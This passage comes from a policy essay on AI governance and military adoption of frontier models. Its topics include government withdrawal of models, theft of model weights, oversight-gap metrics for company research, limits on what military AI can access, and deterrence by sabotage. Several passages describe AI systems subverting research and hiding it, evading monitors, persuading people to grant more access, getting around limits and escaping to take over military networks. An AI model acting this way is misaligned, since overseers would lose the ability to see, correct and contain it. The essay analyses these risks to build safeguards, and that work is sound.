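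A withdrawal like this puts customers further behind the developer. This one cut off the models' users, but Anthropic's American staff could apparently keep working on the next models. If a fast takeoff had been under way, the company could have built another generation in those 19 days. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary and points out that it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

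The order also targeted people misusing a released model, and would have done little about a model that misbehaved inside the company that developed it. OpenAI's agents began their attack less than two weeks after the government lifted the controls on Anthropic.

Still, the episode is evidence that a government can cut off outside access to a model within hours. That could be useful if a widely used model turned out to be dangerous, provided the military did not already depend on it.

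### Shutting out a supplier

The defence department used a different power earlier in the year, in its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Officials wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". In February the department moved to stop doing business with Anthropic and make its contractors do the same, and it designated the company a "supply-chain risk". The Next Web reported in October that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation.

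How much excluding a company lengthens the military's lag depends on how good the alternatives are. The Pentagon had other suppliers, so it could replace Claude in about seven months. But if the excluded company were the first to develop the next generation of models, the military would have to wait for another company to catch up as well as for its own approvals. If the second company were three months behind and the military needed four months to field a model, the military would be seven months behind the leader. Fielding the model faster could not reduce that lag below three months.

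The ban did not stop the NSA, which was using Mythos by April even though its parent department was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Evidently, an agency that needs a particular model badly enough can use it despite a dispute with the company, at least if the agency works in secret. Soldiers and office staff who depend on the department's ordinary contracts have no such way around the ban.

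Shutting out a supplier also has some safety benefits, because a misaligned model can't misuse military passwords that nobody has given it. But officials who stop working with a company may learn less about what it is building, which matters more if that company is close to dangerous capability.

### A government-run project

The government could shorten the wait for a new model most directly by building it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to develop human-level AI. He did not think private companies could keep such a system secure or should be in charge of it. He expected something closer to the defence department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to outright nationalisation.

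The measures of 2026 fall well short of a government project, because companies still build the models. Under such a project, the state would have each generation as soon as it worked. In the earlier example, that would help only as much as a 90-day window, because government ownership does not by itself speed up testing or training.

The Manhattan Project is an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants a short lag. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after first testing one on 16 July 1945. Crews had trained and engineers had modified aircraft while scientists were still building the bomb. A military could prepare for a new AI model in the same way, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses rather than one, and its users would keep discovering what it could do after they had started relying on it.

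A government project would blur the difference between laboratory first and military first. The dangerous model would still appear in a laboratory, but one owned by the state and perhaps by the defence department. A misaligned system might then start close to military networks and to the officials who decide how to use it.

Rivals would also notice. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that this prospect could push other states to threaten or attack first. A project could therefore create the wartime pressure that makes armed forces field models with less testing. It might also give one authority the power to slow development near the threshold of dangerous capability, if that authority were willing to use it.

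### Stolen models

A rival's military could also get a model by stealing its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model and leave out some of its safeguards. Much of the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, comes from separate AI systems that check requests and block dangerous ones, and a thief would have no reason to run those systems.

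Theft can make the lag shorter for a rival than for the developer's own country. Suppose spies copy a model a month after it first works, engineers take a month to get it running, as they do in *AI 2027*, and the rival's military fields it in another month. The rival's lag is three months. If the home military waits three months for the model's release and takes another month to field it, its lag is four months.

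But a single theft gives the rival only one generation of model. In a gradual takeoff, that model could be useful for years. In a fast takeoff, it would be out of date within weeks, unless the rival also stole the next one or used the first to speed up its own research.

If a company never releases its best model, its own country's armed forces may never get it, while a foreign intelligence service can still try to steal it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow more time for security. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also delayed some of its training and tightened controls on access to its models' weights.

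These delays are the clearest cases from 2026 of companies postponing the next model. The access rules, the withdrawal and the dispute with Anthropic mostly affected who could use existing models. Postponing a model can change the order even when 30 days of early access can't. If the company in the fast takeoff example had waited an extra month before building generation 5, a military with a three-month lag would have fielded generation 2 in time, and one with a one-month lag would have fielded generation 4.

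## Which safeguards does each order call for?

Anthropic and OpenAI postponed some of their training in 2026 to guard against theft and against models that misbehave inside a company. Such delays protect much less against a model that behaves well in a laboratory but badly on a weapons network. No government has enough skilled testers and engineers to guard fully against both kinds of risk, so it should assign them partly according to whether it expects military integration or dangerous capability to come first.

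### Safeguards inside companies

If dangerous capability appears in a laboratory first, the safeguards have to work before any customer has the model. The company needs to supervise how it uses its own models and protect their weights from theft. People outside the company need some way to see its automated research, and somebody needs the power to slow that research down.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that could give early warning. Several of them track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by helping people check. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 changes to its code each day and its staff properly check 800. If the agents start making 4,000 changes and better tools let staff check 2,000,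 the gap grows from 200 to 2,000 even though staff are checking more than before.

Four of the metrics bear most directly on whether people still control the research:

| What the company measures | Warning sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run | Managers adopt AI recommendations with little change | Staff may understate AI's role |
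| How researchers spend their time | Less time goes on checking AI's work | Time spent says little about quality |
| Defects in AI's work | More serious faults turn up after review | Some faults stay hidden for a long time |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Attempts become more frequent or more serious | AI may conceal them |

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. They would be especially worried if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while its work contained more defects.

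Counts of subversion need particular care, because a company that gets worse at catching misbehaviour will report less of it. Another of the metrics helps with this. Staff instruct an AI to sabotage experiments in a copy of the company's systems, then measure how often the usual monitoring catches it. Suppose a company reports ten real incidents in each of two quarters, but its catch rate in these tests falls from 50% to 25%. The true numbers are then roughly

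10 / 0.5 = 20 in the first quarter, and 10 / 0.25 = 40 in the second

so misbehaviour may have doubled while the reported figure stayed the same. Even this could be too low, since an AI with its own reasons to hide something may hide it better than one that is following instructions.

Job cuts would be a poor warning sign of full automation. People may become more valuable as AI improves, until it can do nearly everything, so the number of researchers could rise shortly before then.

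Companies may not want to publish much of this, because it could reveal their strategy or make their products look unsafe. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide a sudden acceleration in one company's research. Quarterly reports are frequent enough if new AI generations arrive every year, but if they arrive every six weeks, a company could build two between reports.

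Early warning is only useful if someone can act on it. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that nobody can safely rehearse the later stages of an intelligence explosion, so people have to control it from the first step. That is a good reason to agree in advance on what would trigger a slowdown. For example, a company could promise to pause automated research if its monitoring caught fewer than 90% of the sabotage attempts in its tests. In a gradual takeoff, managers could debate a bad result for months and still have time to respond. In the earlier example of a fast takeoff, the last two generations came 11 days apart, so even two weeks of discussion would be too long.

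### Safeguards in armed forces

If militaries integrate AI first, they will give each model data, tools and authority that it never had inside the company. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, suggest how to limit the danger without knowing exactly what a model can do. Researchers still disagree about which abilities could lead to a loss of control, and how much of each would be enough. A military can control three other things:

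- the deployment context, which is where it uses the model and for what
- the model's affordances, which are the tools and connections through which it can affect the world
- the model's permissions, which are the actions it may take with those tools.

Stix and colleagues compare an AI that transcribes old documents in a military archive with one in a targeting system. Only targeting is a high-stakes context, because mistakes there could kill people and spread before anyone had time to react.

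Suppose a headquarters wants an AI to suggest targets from drone footage. The AI needs access to the footage and to the list of proposed targets. It doesn't need a connection to the weapons, so engineers should leave that out. Its permissions then allow it to add suggestions to the list, but not to approve them or to remove a hospital from the list of protected sites.

Officers would also need to ask what else the AI's mistakes could affect. If another program automatically plans drone flights from the list of proposed targets, a bad suggestion could send drones across a border before anyone has approved a strike. Officers should repeat the whole review whenever a more capable model replaces the old one, which could be every month or two under the Pentagon's 30-day target. Stix and colleagues would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

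Limits like these make AI less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect competition to gradually weaken them. A much more capable AI might also persuade people to give it more access, or find a way around the limits by itself.

Testing is the other main safeguard before fielding, and the Pentagon has weakened it while speeding up adoption. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office roughly in half in May 2025. Congress later authorised a testing sandbox and an evaluation team, but the department missed the deadlines for both. The latest public test results for Maven are from 2024, when it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Newer models may have closed that gap, but nobody outside the programme can tell.

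Kane and Chaudhry separate two checks that people often confuse. A security accreditation tests whether software would endanger the network it runs on, and a single one can take 12 to 18 months. A capability evaluation tests whether the software does what its seller claims, and how it fails. Rather than slow everything down, they would give frequently updated models provisional accreditation and monitor them continuously, but still require a separate capability evaluation. This could shorten the integration lag without putting an untested model in a targeting cell.

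Even a well-staffed testing office would struggle in a fast takeoff, because its results would often apply to a model the developer had already replaced. Keeping AI disconnected from weapons protects against the next model as well as the current one, at least until a model can get around that barrier. The faster AI improves, the more a military should rely on limiting AI's access rather than on test results.

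The third safeguard is the ability to withdraw a model. In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of authorised suppliers of leading models on its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Extra suppliers make any one model easier to drop, but they also give the testers eight companies' models to examine. Extra suppliers don't help if all the models share a fault, so headquarters would also need to practise working without AI.

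### A simple comparison

A government that can afford only one more safeguard has to choose between the two settings. The following comparison is illustrative. Let *p* be the chance that dangerous capability appears before military integration, and suppose that the harm would be equally bad in either order. A company-level measure, such as better monitoring of internal agents, cuts the risk by *x* in both orders, because every model starts inside a company. A military-level measure costs the same and cuts the risk by *y*, but only if integration comes first. The expected reductions are

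company measure: p × x + (1 − p) × x = x

military measure: (1 − p) × y

so the company measure is better when

x > (1 − p) × y

If *p* is 50%, the military measure has to cut risk by twice as much as the company measure to match it. The table shows how large a cut it would need to match a company measure that cuts risk by 20%.

| Chance that danger comes first (p) | Cut the military measure needs |
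|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 100% |

At 80%, the military measure would have to be perfect. The forecasts compared earlier imply very different values of *p*, but the company measure has an advantage at each because it works in both orders.

That advantage assumes the company measure works equally well in both orders, which it often doesn't. A developer can't test its model on classified data it isn't allowed to see, with special tools it doesn't have, or against an enemy trying to deceive it. Suppose *p* is 50% and the company measure cuts risk by 20% if danger comes first, but by only 5% if integration does. Its average is then 12.5%, and a military measure needs to cut risk by only 25% when integration comes first to match it, instead of 40%.

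The harm from a failure may also differ between the two orders. Suppose the company measure again cuts risk by 20% in both. If a failure would be three times as bad when armed forces already depend on AI, the military measure must cut risk by about 27% to match the company measure. If a failure would instead be three times as bad when dangerous capability comes first, perhaps because nobody has time to respond, the military measure must cut risk by 80%.

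The comparison also undervalues military safeguards by giving them no value when danger comes first. An AI that escaped from a company might later try to take over military networks, and strict limits on access could stop it. Governments can also combine the two kinds of measure. With *p* at 50%, a 20% company measure and a 40% military one each cut the total risk by 20%. If their effects are independent, together they cut it by 36%, so a government that can adopt both usually should.

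### Windows of vulnerability

These safeguards mostly concern one country's companies and armed forces, but a rival may react to AI progress long before anyone loses control. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment discussed this danger with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in November 2025. Winter-Levy said that if AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than other states can adapt, it opens a window of vulnerability in which one state might be tempted to attack or another might panic.

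Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Lalwani described three ways to take it away: destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or building missile defences that stop the retaliation. A fast takeoff might make any of these possible before the rival had protected itself. Winter-Levy added that the rival might not notice this happening. Other countries can see a country filling the ocean with sensors, but they can't see it improve the software that analyses data it already collects.

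Their main reply is that nuclear forces would still limit what a sudden lead could achieve. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar hardly works through seawater. One surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find every one at the same moment. Suppose a rival has ten at sea and AI gives a 95% chance of finding each. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding them all is

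0.95^10 ≈ 60%

which leaves a 40% chance of devastating retaliation. The attacker also couldn't rehearse on the real target, and the defender could confuse the search cheaply, for instance by playing recordings of submarines underwater.

A fast takeoff doesn't remove these obstacles, and the integration lag adds another. A company might take only a week to invent a better way to find submarines, but its country's navy would still need to build the equipment, test it and plan an attack with no room for error. Slow adoption leaves a military unprepared for a dangerous AI, but it also stops the military from quickly using a good one against a rival.

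This reply is weakest on networks. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider cyberattack perhaps the most plausible way to stop a nuclear response, and AI adoption has also been fastest in hacking, as the NSA's use of Mythos suggests. A dangerous window could therefore open in cyberspace while submarines remained nearly impossible to find.

Gradual progress could cause trouble too, because some defences take decades to change. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Ten years at that pace would bring a century's worth of progress before the last of America's planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol. Physics may prevent such large gains, but a navy can't redesign its submarines every time sensors improve.

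Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states might also be quick to fire in a crisis if they merely believed their weapons were vulnerable. They say this could happen even if countermeasures could defeat a superintelligence's attempts to disarm a nuclear power, an argument they attribute to the political scientist James Fearon.

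### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any rival that tries. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state has reason to make the threat whatever it thinks about alignment, because a rival that loses control of a superintelligence endangers everyone, and a rival that keeps control may dominate everyone else.

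The threat would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what the rival was building. Saboteurs might then secretly spoil its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, the state could openly attack the computers or power supply of a data centre, and eventually bomb it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already in roughly this situation, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. To keep it stable, they want states to explain in advance what would provoke each step, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

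Critics doubt that states would see the danger, believe the threat or manage to carry it out. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it. He isn't confident that sabotage could delay a project by even a few months, and he expects human saboteurs to become less useful as AI does and checks more of the work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) stresses that the scheme needs a level of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time.

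Supporters and critics of AI deterrence also disagree about whether powerful states would think far enough ahead to act. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the doubters include Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. AI Frontiers replies that national security officials will understand the stakes, and that even a country's allies would be alarmed if it let AI design its own successors. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but would be more willing to risk war if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

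Takeoff speed determines which of these problems is worst. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a rival recognises the danger when generation 3 first works. In the gradual takeoff it would have a year to stop generation 5, but nothing dramatic would happen in that year to justify bombing a nuclear power's data centres. In the fast takeoff the danger would be more obvious, but the rival would have only about five weeks to confirm it, choose a response and carry it out. The proposal seems to need progress fast enough to frighten leaders but slow enough for them to act.

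If sabotage did work, it would matter more in the fast takeoff. An attack that delayed generation 5 by three months would let the home country's military, with its four-month lag, field generation 3 before generation 5 arrived, instead of only generation 1. In the gradual takeoff, that military would have generation 4 either way. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see extra time for safety research as a benefit of deterrence, but they expect it to be temporary because better chips and algorithms will keep making powerful AI easier to build.

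Sabotage could also undermine the safeguards inside companies. Spoiled training data might only make a model perform worse than expected, or it might leave the model misaligned in ways its developer doesn't notice. Stronger security for model weights would keep out thieves, but also the spies and saboteurs that the gentler steps depend on. A worried rival might then have little left to threaten except open attack.

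An open attack on a data centre would be more dangerous after military integration. Bombing one that only trains new models destroys a company's project, but if the data centre also runs the software an army uses to find targets and defend its networks, the army's commanders could easily mistake the attack for the start of a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to tell threatening AI projects apart from ordinary services, which would be much easier if armed forces kept their own AI in separate buildings.
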